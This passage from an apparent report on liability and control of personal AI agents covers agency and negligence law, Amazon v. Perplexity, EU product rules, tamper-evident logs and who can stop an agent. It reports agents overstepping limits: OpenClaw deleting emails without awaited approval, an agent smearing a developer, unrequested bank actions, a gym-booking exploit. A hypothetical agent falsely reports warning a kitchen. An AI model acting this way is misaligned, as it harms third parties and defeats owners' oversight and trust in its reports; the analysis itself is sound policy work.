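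The news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI had made up. The site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised publicly and took responsibility. Readers knew whom to blame, and both the reporter and the site had reputations to protect. MJ Rathbun's operator also offered an explanation, but had no reputation at stake under that name, and nobody could check what they said.

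### One bad order and five parties

Attribution gets harder when several people contributed to the harm. Suppose Ana holds another dinner and has her OpenClaw agent order the food. The agent runs on a hosted model and uses a skill a stranger wrote for a delivery site. The agent finds the note about Ben's allergy and uses the skill to add "no peanuts" to the order. The skill puts those words in a field that the site stopped reading last month, so the restaurant never receives them. The agent tells Ana it has warned the kitchen, and Ben ends up in hospital with a $10,000 bill.

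| Party | What it knew | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, the owner | Ben's allergy, and that a stranger had written the skill | The request, the choice of skill and the approval settings |
| Harness developer | That owners install strangers' skills, but nothing about this order | The default settings, and whether the agent must check an order before reporting success |
| Skill author | How the code sent notes, but perhaps not that the site had changed | The faulty code |
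| Model provider | The text the agent sent to the model, including the allergy | How readily the model reports success without checking |
| Delivery site | That it no longer read the field | The order form, and whether it rejects notes it can't use |

Ana, the skill's author and the model provider can each plausibly blame another. Ana could have phoned the restaurant, but her agent had told her there was no need. The skill's author could have fixed the code, but may not have known it was broken. The model provider had the relevant text on its servers, but nobody there would have read it.

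Suppose a court finds Ana 30% responsible for Ben's $10,000 loss, the skill's author 40% and the site 30%, but the author is anonymous and nobody can find them. In some US states, each defendant pays only their own share, so Ben gets $6,000 and bears the other $4,000 himself. In others, he can collect the full $10,000 from either Ana or the site, so they have to cover the author's share.

If Ana had used Muse, Meta would have supplied the harness, the model and the machine, and decided which skills to allow. Ben would have had fewer parties to find, and one of them, Meta, could certainly pay. This is an advantage of company agents for people who never chose to deal with an agent.

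It is smaller if the company's contracts leave responsibility vague. EqualAI, which Vogel runs, had executives act out a crisis at an invented company whose agent had gone wrong. Vogel reports that the company's records were too thin to reconstruct what the agent had done, its contracts with suppliers did not cover who answers for an agent's errors, and nobody had assigned responsibility for oversight. Vogel wants companies to decide, before they release an agent, who will investigate its unauthorised actions, who can halt it and how users will get their money back.

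### Authority, carelessness and defects

The law of agency, which covers people who act for others (their principals), seems the natural place to look for a rule. A human agent has actual authority to do something when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. The agent has apparent authority when outsiders reasonably believe the agent is authorised because of something the principal did.

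Actual authority fits software badly because it depends on an agent's reasonable belief, and the law does not treat programs as having beliefs. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that courts often follow, treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it. On that view, Yeh booked the unwanted restaurant table himself, with a faulty tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. An owner in Yeh's position would therefore struggle to avoid a cancellation fee just by showing that he never saw the booking.

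Apparent authority works better, because it depends on what the outsider could reasonably believe. Robb's buyer got messages from Robb's own account and could reasonably believe them. But what counts as reasonable may change once people know that agents run many accounts. If a message is labelled as written by an AI, or offers a new car for $5, the buyer may have to check with the owner before relying on it.

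An injured person who has no contract with the owner will usually have to prove negligence, which means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and caused the damage as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution when

B < P × L

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. MJ Rathbun's operator could have read the post in about five minutes, worth $1.67 at $20 an hour. If one unread post in 1,000 did $5,000 of damage to someone's reputation, the expected loss would be $5, and skipping the check would be negligent.

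The operator's own interests favoured the opposite choice, because they would have paid none of that $5. Liability gives owners a reason to count other people's losses when they decide how closely to watch an agent. But nobody knows *P* for a typical agent. The victim must also prove that the carelessness caused the harm, which is hard when the same instructions might produce a harmless post the next day. Negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses.

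Product liability makes the maker of a defective product pay for injuries it causes, often without proof of carelessness. It suits a toaster, which has one maker and is finished when it leaves the factory. It is harder to apply to an agent, because owners add skills and memories long after they get it, and a model that makes occasional mistakes may still be as good as any available. US courts have also disagreed on whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI, a maker of chatbot companions, go ahead where they concerned defects in its app's design.

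### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known lawsuit over agents so far concerned the simpler question of who is using a website when an agent does the clicking. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), dated 31 October, Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and to identify its agents openly. Amazon sued in November.

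Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California statute. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what a company must prove under the CFAA. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information. The access must also have caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year.

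*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) was a helpful precedent for Amazon. Mondaq explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in that case that a platform can shut out another company even when users have given that company their passwords. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney called the Perplexity case a close question but granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the whole case. She found that Amazon had probably not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had allowed. The Ninth Circuit paused her order on 17 March, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

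Three appeal judges cancelled the injunction on 4 August. They reasoned as follows:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission. That word covers people and companies, and the Assistant is a tool.
2. To access a computer means to enter it.
3. The user's browser asks Amazon for a page and displays it. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions.
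4. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's, so the user enters Amazon's computers, and Perplexity does not.

Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers played an active role because they directed what the Assistant did in password-protected parts of the store. Perplexity compared the Assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address at a checkout. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, points out that the judges did not choose between these positions. They held only that receiving screenshots and sending directions does not by itself count as entering Amazon's servers. They distinguished *Power Ventures* because the defendant in that case had caused messages to appear on Facebook directly from its own systems.

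The CFAA is also a criminal law, and American courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in favour of the accused, a principle called the rule of lenity. The law firm WSGR reports that the judges worried that, if Amazon's reading were right, prosecutors might charge ordinary users with helping Perplexity to break in. The California claim failed because that statute also depends on who is behind the access.

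The judges were also not persuaded that Amazon would suffer serious harm without the injunction. Amazon had argued, among other things, that the Assistant might not find shoppers the best product or price, but Cooley says the court found this argument weak and abstract. On 18 August, according to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

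The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win these two claims on the evidence so far. They expressly left open claims in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence, and Cooley expects breach of contract claims to remain possible too. Winning on the CFAA may not be enough for Perplexity. Ropes & Gray note that the data company hiQ won a CFAA appeal against LinkedIn in 2022, but then lost over its breach of LinkedIn's user agreement and accepted a $500,000 judgment.

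### Whose computer opens the page

The decision favours agents that run on their owner's machine. Cooley warns that a company could still be liable if its agent is more autonomous than Comet or if its servers communicate directly with the website. Most personal agents meet at least one of these conditions.

| Agent | Whose computer contacts the shop | Comparison with Comet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw at home, ordering what its owner asked for | The owner's | Very similar |
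| OpenClaw at home, ordering on a timer | The owner's | Same route, but less direction from the user |
| Muse or a dot | The company's, in its cloud | The company's own machine contacts the shop |

An owner might notice no difference between these agents, but OpenAI would have a weaker defence than Perplexity if a shop sued over a dot. WSGR advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools use. A company could follow that advice by running the browser on the user's computer while keeping the model, memory and decisions on its own servers. That would decentralise the machine layer for legal reasons but give the owner little more control.

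The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the ruling as a protection for people who build tools for users. But if the user is the one accessing Amazon, Amazon can also direct its complaints at the user. McCarthy (2026) approves of the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In a comment on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's users and quotes a footnote in which the judges say Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

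A hacking case against a shopper looks unlikely, since the judges read the law narrowly, partly to protect users. A contract dispute is much more plausible. Amazon would gain little by suing a shopper over an agent's routine purchase, but it could close the account, and the shopper could appeal only to Amazon. Goldman worries that people could run into legal trouble on any site whose terms they had not checked. He also acknowledges that Amazon had clearly refused permission and that site operators need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

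The ruling moves some responsibility onto users, but only for entering the site. It doesn't make them liable for the Assistant's mistakes, and they may still have claims against Perplexity when the Assistant buys the wrong thing.

It could also leave nobody liable for some acts under the CFAA. Suppose the Australian gym case had happened in California. The agent that found the flaw in the booking system is a tool. If the agent ran on its user's computer, the company that made it never contacted the gym's server. The user did enter the system, but he intended to book a class, not to get around the gym's limits or remove someone from a waitlist. A law against intentional access might therefore not apply to any of them, although the person who lost a place could still try to prove negligence.

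### California, Congress and the European Union

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants in civil cases can't argue that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so it would apply to Ana too, although Vogel describes it as a rule for companies. Ana could still argue that she could not have foreseen the harm, or that the skill's author was more to blame. The law removes a defence without creating a new duty, and Ben would still have to prove that someone was careless.

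After its website's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, Air Canada suggested to a British Columbia tribunal in 2024 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The case was easy because the airline ran the chatbot itself and the customer knew whom to claim against.

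According to Vogel, a proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold developers and operators responsible under federal anti-hacking law when they are reckless and their agents do damage. This could cover some of the cases that the Perplexity ruling leaves out, because responsibility would depend on how the developer or operator behaved and not just on who entered the computer. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. A developer who released a booking agent after seeing it break into other systems in tests might count as reckless, while an owner who had never heard of the problem probably would not. The proposal's reach would depend heavily on whether "operator" includes ordinary owners.

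The European Union has gone further on defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A company can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless, and so can the supplier of a faulty component, such as a model. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that its product was defective if it refuses. They can also ease the burden of proof when a case is so technical that the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove. OpenAI brought dots to Europe a week before the new rules start, but an update that substantially changes dots could count as a new product.

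Ben's hospital bill and the loss of someone's family photographs would both qualify under the directive, which covers injury, damage to property and the destruction of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses or violations of privacy, so neither Yeh's $200 fee nor the disclosure of Robb's address would count. Europeans could still seek compensation for a privacy violation under the GDPR.

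The directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who wrote Ana's skill would fall under that exemption, and OpenClaw's developers might. If Ana lived in Lisbon, Ben could bring a product claim against her model provider only if the model itself was defective. Otherwise, he would have to prove under national law that Ana or the site was negligent. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025. European law will therefore protect people better from a company's agent than from one that a friend put together at home. The exemption exists for a good reason, since volunteers might stop publishing free software if a stranger's hospital bill could ruin them, but it leaves the victim to bear the cost.

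### Incidents that take months to surface

Legal rights are useful only to people who discover that an agent has harmed them. The security firm Manifold recorded 59 incidents, most of which security controls missed, and the median time to discovery was 70 days. If the companies involved had deleted their records after 30 days, they would have lost the evidence in at least half of the cases before anyone knew to look for it.

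Vogel adds that 42 of the 59 became public from July to October 2026, about ten a month, compared with one or two a month in the previous year. The rise could mean that agents are causing more trouble, that more people are using them, or that researchers and journalists have started paying attention. Separating these explanations would require a count of how many agents were running.

A company called Manifold Security, apparently the same firm, sells software that alerts developers when agents stray, as Harff reports in *An AI agent leaked Instagram and Facebook user data*. It therefore benefits if people believe that existing controls miss most incidents. This is a reason to check the individual cases, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, from another vendor, separates attacks in ordinary use from failures without an attacker, disclosed vulnerabilities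 and research demonstrations, and separately records whether anyone suffered real consequences. The totals Vogel gives don't make these distinctions.

Vogel would like companies to report and study their agents' failures, as airlines do with near misses. Pilots have employers and licences, so regulators know whom to ask. But an owner whose home agent nearly sends their medical records to a stranger has nobody to report it to, and may prefer to keep quiet.

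### Identifiers and logs

Shambaugh wants rules that would make operators liable for their agents and owners traceable, with duties for platforms to enforce them. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe technical systems that could support such rules. They propose giving each agent an identifier and, where the situation calls for it, tying that identifier to a person or company. It could work much like a car's number plate:

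1. The owner proves who they are to an issuer, such as a bank or a government office.
2. The issuer gives the agent a signed identifier.
3. The agent presents the identifier when it posts, buys or signs up for something.
4. If it causes harm, the victim reports the identifier, and the issuer reveals the owner's name if a court orders it to.

With an identifier, Shambaugh would have known where to send a complaint, but he would also have needed a log of the agent's instructions and actions to find out whether anyone had ordered the attack. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan, Ezell and colleagues, proposes both identifiers and activity logs, and considers how computing and service providers could help when no single company runs the agent.

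A log on the owner's own machine is easy to rewrite after something has gone wrong, but there is a standard way to make changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and a small change to the text produces a completely different code. The software computes a new code for each log entry *e* from the entry itself and the previous code:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Changing an old entry changes its code and the code of every later entry. If the owner sends the latest code to an outside party each night, nobody can alter that day's entries afterwards without being detected. The outside party learns nothing useful about the contents. If MJ Rathbun's operator had done this, they could have proved that the SOUL.md file they published was the one the agent had before the attack. However, the method would not have revealed any instructions that the operator left out of the log from the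 start.

Logs also create a privacy problem, because a complete record of what Ana's agent did would include Ben's allergy and everyone's emails. Keeping the log at home and storing only the codes elsewhere avoids giving all of this to a company. But then an investigator needs Ana's cooperation or a court order to read the log.

A more serious problem with identifiers is that they reduce people's anonymity. If an agent showed the same identifier to a pharmacy, a trade union and a newspaper, those organisations could combine their records and learn a good deal about its owner. Using a different identifier for each service would prevent that, though the issuer could still link the identifiers. A whistle-blower might trust the issuer not to reveal their identity to their employer, but a dissident whose government controls the issuer would have good reason not to use an agent at all.

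Like signed credentials, identifiers also make it easier to shut agents out. Amazon demanded that the Assistant identify itself, citing transparency, but this would have let Amazon block it. Hiding the owner's name doesn't solve the problem, since a shop only needs to know that a visitor is an agent to block it.

People with something to hide are also the least likely to comply. Someone running an open-weight model at home can leave out the identifier and have the agent pose as a person using a browser. If websites respond by asking every visitor to prove that they are human, people without agents will also lose some anonymity.

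How strictly an agent must be identified could depend on what it does. An agent that reads public pages hardly needs an identifier, while one that submits code to a library with 130 million monthly downloads might need a traceable owner. Some services could accept a deposit instead of a name. If an anonymous agent's owner deposited $500 before it posted, a person it harmed could be compensated without anyone learning who the owner was. But $500 would not cover Ben's $10,000 hospital bill, so riskier tasks would need insurance, and an insurer would probably want to know whom it was insuring.

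## Who can stop or correct an agent

Intervention aims to stop or correct an agent while the damage is still small, whereas insurance and lawsuits deal with harm after it has happened. The owner is the obvious person to intervene. But an agent needs a computer, a model, accounts and often money, and somebody else usually controls at least one of these. That person or company can also intervene, whether or not the owner agrees.

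These intervention points differ in who can act, how fast the action takes effect, how many agents it reaches, and how much harmless use it also stops. An owner who shuts down the laptop running an agent stops one agent in seconds without affecting anyone else. A bank that blocks every agent may affect thousands, including those that only check balances.

How quickly an agent can be corrected depends partly on how long it takes to notice a problem. In the incident record that Vogel cites, the median time to discovery was 70 days. If the repair then takes a day, the harm can last 71 days. Cutting the repair to an hour would shorten that by just over 1%, while halving the time to discovery would shorten it by 49%.

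### The owner

Owners can intervene most precisely, because they know what they wanted. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's AI lab, asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox, suggest what to delete and wait for her approval, but it began deleting emails without it. Yue wrote on X that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. By her account, OpenClaw lost the instruction to wait when it compressed a long conversation.

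A stop message sent through chat is more text for the model to process, so it works only if the model processes it in time and follows it. Shutting down the program doesn't depend on the model, but it may not be enough if the agent has started other programs, as Ash did when it set up two that had no stopping condition. Someone who uses a company's agent has to rely on the company's controls, which didn't work for the Instinct tester who tried to disconnect her inbox.

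Owners are also a poor safeguard when they aren't watching or don't mind the harm. MJ Rathbun's operator knew about the attack on Scott Shambaugh and left the agent running for six more days.

### The computer it runs on

On 2 October 2026 Apple announced that it would restrict Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that lets an app read nearly all of a user's files, including mail, messages and browsing history. Grantham-Philips quotes Apple's warning that the risks "will grow substantially" as agents become more capable. The new controls will let users grant this access only "with very explicit user action".

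The operating system can enforce such a limit on every app, whichever model the app uses, but it can't distinguish an agent from other software that needs the same access. Apple described the setting in its notice as a way to let backup apps work. In *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, Voorhees (2026) calls that nonsense and lists other apps on his Mac that have the permission, including a file manager, a news reader, a football game and Apple's own image editor. He accepts that agents are risky. The notice doesn't make clear whether users will face an extra confirmation or whether Apple will ban some kinds of apps. A confirmation would add a few clicks, whereas a ban could disable useful software and favour Apple, which has its own assistant.

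Apple's controls also apply only on the Mac. They can limit what Muse reads there, but not what it does on Meta's servers with an email account the owner has connected.

A host, the company that rents out the machine an agent runs on, can switch off everything on that machine. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, because it thought Parler was doing too little to remove violent posts. Parler went offline and took about a month to return with another host. A host can probably stop a personal agent quickly, but the agent may start again elsewhere because it is much easier to move than a social network. The host also knows little about what a customer's agent is doing unless somebody complains.

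### Software makers and skill directories

Meta's repair of its Muse app for Mac in September shows how well a central fix can work. On 21 September the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a zero-day, a flaw that becomes known before its maker has a fix. Malware already running on a Mac could change a hidden setting in Muse so that the app sent its dictation traffic, including the token that controls the agent, to an attacker. Wardle used a hijacked Muse session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it.

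Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Meta fixed the app within a day by removing the setting. Muse had 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, though only Mac users needed this fix. Removing the setting stopped almost no harmless use, because ordinary users had never heard of it. A weakness was that only Meta could change the app, even though Wardle could find the flaw. A new version also doesn't by itself cancel a token that someone has already stolen.

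OpenClaw had a similar flaw in January. An owner who clicked a malicious link could give an attacker the token that controls their agent. The project released a fix by the end of the month, but each owner had to install it. The maintainers of an open harness can publish a fix as quickly as a company can, and anyone can check the code or write their own fix, but the maintainers can't make people use it. They have more influence over new installations because they choose the default settings. OpenClaw's maintainers chose to leave the sandbox off by default in version 2.0.

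Skill directories can stop new installations of a harmful skill. In February, Koi Security reported 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, many of which installed software that steals passwords. OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal, a malware scanning service, to check every skill and block downloads of those it considered malicious. Scanners miss some attacks, such as the opinion-planting skill that passed ClawHub's checks. Removing a skill from the directory also doesn't remove the copies that owners have already installed, and the author of a skill removed by mistake may lose most of their users.

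### Model providers

A model provider can affect all its customers at once by changing the model, or one customer by cancelling their access. The Financial Data Exchange (FDX, 2026), which sets standards for sharing bank data, says some large providers have trained or instructed their models to refuse to log in to a bank with a customer's password. FDX adds that open-source tools can still log in this way, and that this traffic is increasing and is harder for banks to detect than large-scale data collection from the cloud.

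A refusal like this protects people who would give their password to an unreliable agent, but it also stops people whose agent would have downloaded a bank statement without trouble. Owners who want the service badly enough can switch to a tool that doesn't refuse, which makes their activity harder for banks to see.

Price changes can have much the same effect as a ban. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw and similar harnesses under its flat-rate Claude subscriptions, so people running them had to pay by usage. Anthropic cited the strain that such tools put on its systems. That is plausible, because an agent that runs every 30 minutes uses far more computing than a person who chats occasionally. But Anthropic also sells its own agent software, and OpenClaw's founder had recently joined OpenAI, a competitor. An outsider can't easily tell how much strain and competition each influenced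 the decision.

### Banks and payment networks

Within one week in October, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab said that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). They still let companies they have approved to fetch data, called authorised connectors, read account balances. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents from its platforms altogether.

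The main problem for banks is that an agent using a customer's password looks much like the customer. Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026) quotes an Axios report from 22 October in which unnamed sources said many banks can't tell whether the customer directed an agent's activity. Some agents had tried to do things their owners did not seem to have asked for. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* explains that banks generally require customers to keep control of their accounts and not share them. Several banks are rewriting their terms to mention agents.

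The banks also worry about who pays for an agent's mistakes. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) reports that a transaction can't count as unauthorised if the customer shared their login. Similarly, under US law on electronic transfers, customers are generally responsible for what someone does with access they gave, until they tell the bank to stop it. So a customer could lose their savings to an agent's mistake and have no right to a refund. Barmann (2026), in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*, expects such customers to turn to their bank anyway.

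David Sacks replied that customers had shared their data willingly and that the agents' visits were "in no way cyberattacks". That is a good answer to anyone who calls the visits break-ins, but it doesn't help a bank decide at three in the morning whether its customer wants a $9,000 transfer.

Little public evidence shows how much harm agents have done in bank accounts. When Morgan Stanley blocked all agents, it had seen no rogue ones. Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, and its chief executive, Richard Wurster, said the total for all agents was "not many". Schwab's figures count only the agents it recognised, so they would miss any that passed for customers.

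Even rare harm could justify a block, however. Let *h* be the share of agent visits that cause a loss, *L* the average loss, and *v* the value to the customer of each harmless visit. Blocking every visit leaves customers and the bank better off overall if

h × L > (1 − h) × v

Suppose a harmful visit by an agent costs $5,000, and a harmless one saves the bank's customer six minutes, worth $2 at $20 an hour. Blocking agents is then worthwhile if more than about one visit in 2,500 is harmful. But the bank doesn't gain the $2, so if it had to cover half of each loss, it would save money by blocking agents even if only one visit in a million were harmful. It would therefore block more than its customers should want, unless they were willing to leave the bank.

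Banks may also lose business to agents that work perfectly. An agent could move $10,000 of idle savings from an account paying 0.1% to a rival's account paying 4%, which would earn the customer $390 more a year. In *Do AI agents create disintermediation risk for banks?*, Pizzolato (2026) reports fears that agents will take over everyday banking and that banks aren't doing enough to stop them. JPMorgan is building its own service for moving spare cash, Smart Cash, and Schwab is introducing a tool called Charley. Wurster told reporters that Schwab wanted control over "authentication and the experience". A broker would want to control authentication for security, but wanting to control the experience seems to have more to do with competition.

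Customers have some choice. *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* (Yang) reports that some smaller banks let agents access customer accounts. If those banks published their losses, comparing them with losses at banks that block agents would provide better evidence than either side has offered so far. Bank of America is also working with agent developers on rules for who pays when something goes wrong, which could make a complete block unnecessary.

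A payment network can stop purchases across many banks and shops. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks after it published American diplomatic cables, although no court had found it guilty of anything. The block took effect within days and affected supporters worldwide. WikiLeaks began to accept Bitcoin the following year. A network could use the same power to stop a fraudulent agent within minutes.

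### Governments

In March 2026, China restricted OpenClaw on office computers in state bodies and banks, citing agents' heavy energy use and the risk that they would leak or delete data. The restrictions covered many workplaces, and the government could expect these employers to obey. But the rules also stopped clerks from using agents for harmless tasks such as arranging meetings.

The restrictions did not stop people from running the software elsewhere, and Tencent and Z.ai offered services based on it. A state can tell its own offices what to install much more easily than it can find out what runs on someone's home laptop. To reach that laptop's owner, it would probably go through the services the agent depends on, such as banks and phone companies.

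Courts are slower but have to hear both sides. Amazon waited four months for a short-lived court order against Perplexity's shopping agent. That delay would be dangerous if an agent were emptying accounts, but in this case it let Perplexity's customers keep using a tool that the appeal judges later declined to block.

### Which points remain

Decentralising an agent removes some of these intervention points and weakens others.

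| Who can intervene | Company-hosted agent | Open harness, hosted model | Open harness, local open-weight model | Self-sovereign agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes, through the company's controls | Yes | Yes | No one person alone |
| Operating system maker | Only on the owner's own devices | Yes | Yes | Little, since the owner's device may not be involved |
| Service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
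| Model provider | Yes | Yes | No, once the owner has the weights | Only if it uses a hosted model |
| Host | Yes, usually the same company | Only if the owner rents a machine | Only if the owner rents a machine | Yes, unless it can move |
| Harness maintainers | Yes, through automatic updates | Only if the owner installs the update | Only if the owner installs the update | Only if its design allows updates |
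| Skill directory | Yes, the company can withdraw a skill | New installations only | New installations only | New installations only, if it uses one |
| Payment network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it uses cards or bank accounts |
| Government | Yes, by ordering the company | Yes, through the provider, services or owner | Yes, through services or the owner | Only through services and hosts |

When someone moves from Muse to OpenClaw with a local model, there is no longer a model provider who can stop or correct the agent, and updates become optional instead of automatic. Control then depends much more on the owner, who can still shut the agent down. It also depends more on the services the agent uses, because they are often the only outsiders who can stop it without the owner's help.

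Self-sovereign agents have no owner either. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) examines why people build them, using interviews with founders, developers and other experts. One attraction is that users don't have to trust an operator. If an ordinary agent manages a group's money, the person who holds its keys can take the money or secretly change the agent's instructions. No one person can do either with a self-sovereign agent. Such an agent could also keep publishing an archive after a government arrested the people who started it.

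Language models still make mistakes, as Hu and colleagues point out, and a protection that prevents a thief from changing the agent also prevents an honest developer from correcting it. Suppose an agent that pays a charity's grants misreads a currency and sends 100 times the right amount. The treasurer can stop an ordinary agent after the first payment, but if the agent is self-sovereign, the treasurer may have to persuade several strangers to act together, or ask the exchanges and banks that receive the money to hold it.

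Some control over such an agent remains. Somebody has to pay for its computer and its model, so it can run out of money and stop. Services can also refuse to deal with it, but only if they recognise it, and refusing doesn't correct whatever is wrong with the agent.

### Powers that can also be misused

The argument for keeping a few shared intervention points is strongest when many agents have the same fault. Suppose a bad update makes 100,000 agents each send one harmful email an hour. If a provider corrects them all after three hours, the agents will have sent 300,000 emails. If each owner has to correct their own agent and takes two days on average, the total will be 4.8 million. The recipients have no access to the agents and can only complain.

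Shared points of control also protect people from agents whose owners would rather not help. Shambaugh couldn't stop the agent MJ Rathbun, but GitHub could have suspended its account. In an entirely decentralised system, some victims would have to rely on an owner they don't know choosing to stop the agent.

Nearly every power that could stop a harmful agent could also stop a rival's agent or a dissident's. A bank can block an agent for stealing or for finding its user better interest rates elsewhere. A payment network can cut off a fraudster or an unpopular publisher. The technical step is the same in each case, and the bank or network can publicly give "security" as the reason. These powers also attract attackers. Whoever takes over the system that updates every Muse could misuse millions of agents at once, which nobody could do by breaking into one laptop.

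Adding points where an agent can be stopped improves safety but also makes harmless agents more likely to be stopped. Suppose each point fails to stop a harmful agent 30% of the time and wrongly stops a harmless one 5% of the time, independently of the others.

| Points that can each stop an agent | Harmful agents that get past all of them | Harmless agents that at least one stops |
|---|---|---|
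| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 14% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 37% |

Going from one intervention point to three removes most of the danger, but going from three to nine removes little more and shuts out nearly a quarter of harmless agents. Real intervention points aren't independent, since nine companies might use the same blocklist and make the same mistakes. Nine would then give less protection than the table suggests, and all nine would block an agent that was put on the list by mistake.

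Blocking an agent can also push people towards ones that are harder to stop. A customer whose bank blocks Muse might give up on agents, or might try an open-source one that imitates a person at a keyboard. FDX describes the alternative as a governed "front door", an official route that works better for customers and developers than sharing a password.

### Rules for stopping and refusing

Several proposals would keep the power to intervene while making it harder to abuse. Many came from participants in FDX's consultation on AI, which drew 30 written submissions and more than 500 pages.

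**Registration.** An agent's operator could register before the agent gets access, so that a bank would know whom to contact when something went wrong. Sean Estrada of the payments company Stripe warned against a separate register at each bank. If 50 agent companies each had to register with 1,000 banks, they would need 50,000 registrations. With one shared register, the companies and banks would need 1,050 connections in total. But removing an agent from a shared register would exclude it from every bank at once, which would be a powerful new way to intervene.

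Some participants at FDX argued that agents don't need identities of their own, because existing contracts and onboarding checks already cover the companies that operate them. That works for Muse, because a bank can sign a contract with Meta, but a person who runs OpenClaw at home has no company to sign for them.

Under what FDX calls bounded delegation, an owner would authorise an agent for a stated purpose and a limited time. The permission would then end without anyone having to notice a problem or revoke it. If permissions last 30 days, an agent loses its access within a month of its owner dying or losing interest. Banks could also let an agent check balances on its own but ask the customer to confirm any transfer. PYMNTS found that consumers want agents to ask before completing a purchase.

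**Standard revocation.** An owner who has connected an agent to 12 services may have to visit all 12 to disconnect it. With a common standard, one instruction could cancel every access token, and each service would confirm the cancellation. The owner could see where access remained from any missing confirmations. Revocation still couldn't recover information that the agent had already passed on.

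**Shared control.** A decision to stop many agents could require several independent people to agree. Suppose three of five people must agree, and each answers an emergency call within an hour 70% of the time. The chance that at least three answer in time is 84%, compared with 70% for one person. If each had a 10% chance of giving in to improper pressure, the chance that at least three would is 0.9%. These figures assume that the five act independently, so they should not all work for the same company or live under the same government. The same arrangement could provide a way to stop a self-sovereign agent in an emergency without giving anyone sole control.

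**Limits on refusal.** The EU's second Payment Services Directive already limits when a bank may refuse an outside company access to a customer's account. Licensed companies can read the account or start a payment if the customer agrees. The bank may refuse only for objective, documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must inform the customer and report the refusal to the regulator.

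A similar rule for agents could let a bank block an agent in an emergency before giving reasons, but require the bank to explain within a few days and let the owner appeal. The bank would also have to hold its own agents to the same standard. If JPMorgan let Smart Cash move money without a confirmation but required one for Muse, it would have to show that Muse was riskier. This would expose some competitive motives that a bank can hide by citing security in general terms.

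The European rule protects only companies with a licence, and people who run an agent at home are unlikely to apply for one. Protecting them too would mean judging agents by what they do, such as whether they stay within a spending limit or confirm transfers with the owner. Banks would need a reliable way to check this on a machine they don't control. Until they have one, a rule that makes it harder to refuse agents will mostly help the large companies that can afford a licence.

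## Arguments about large-scale harm

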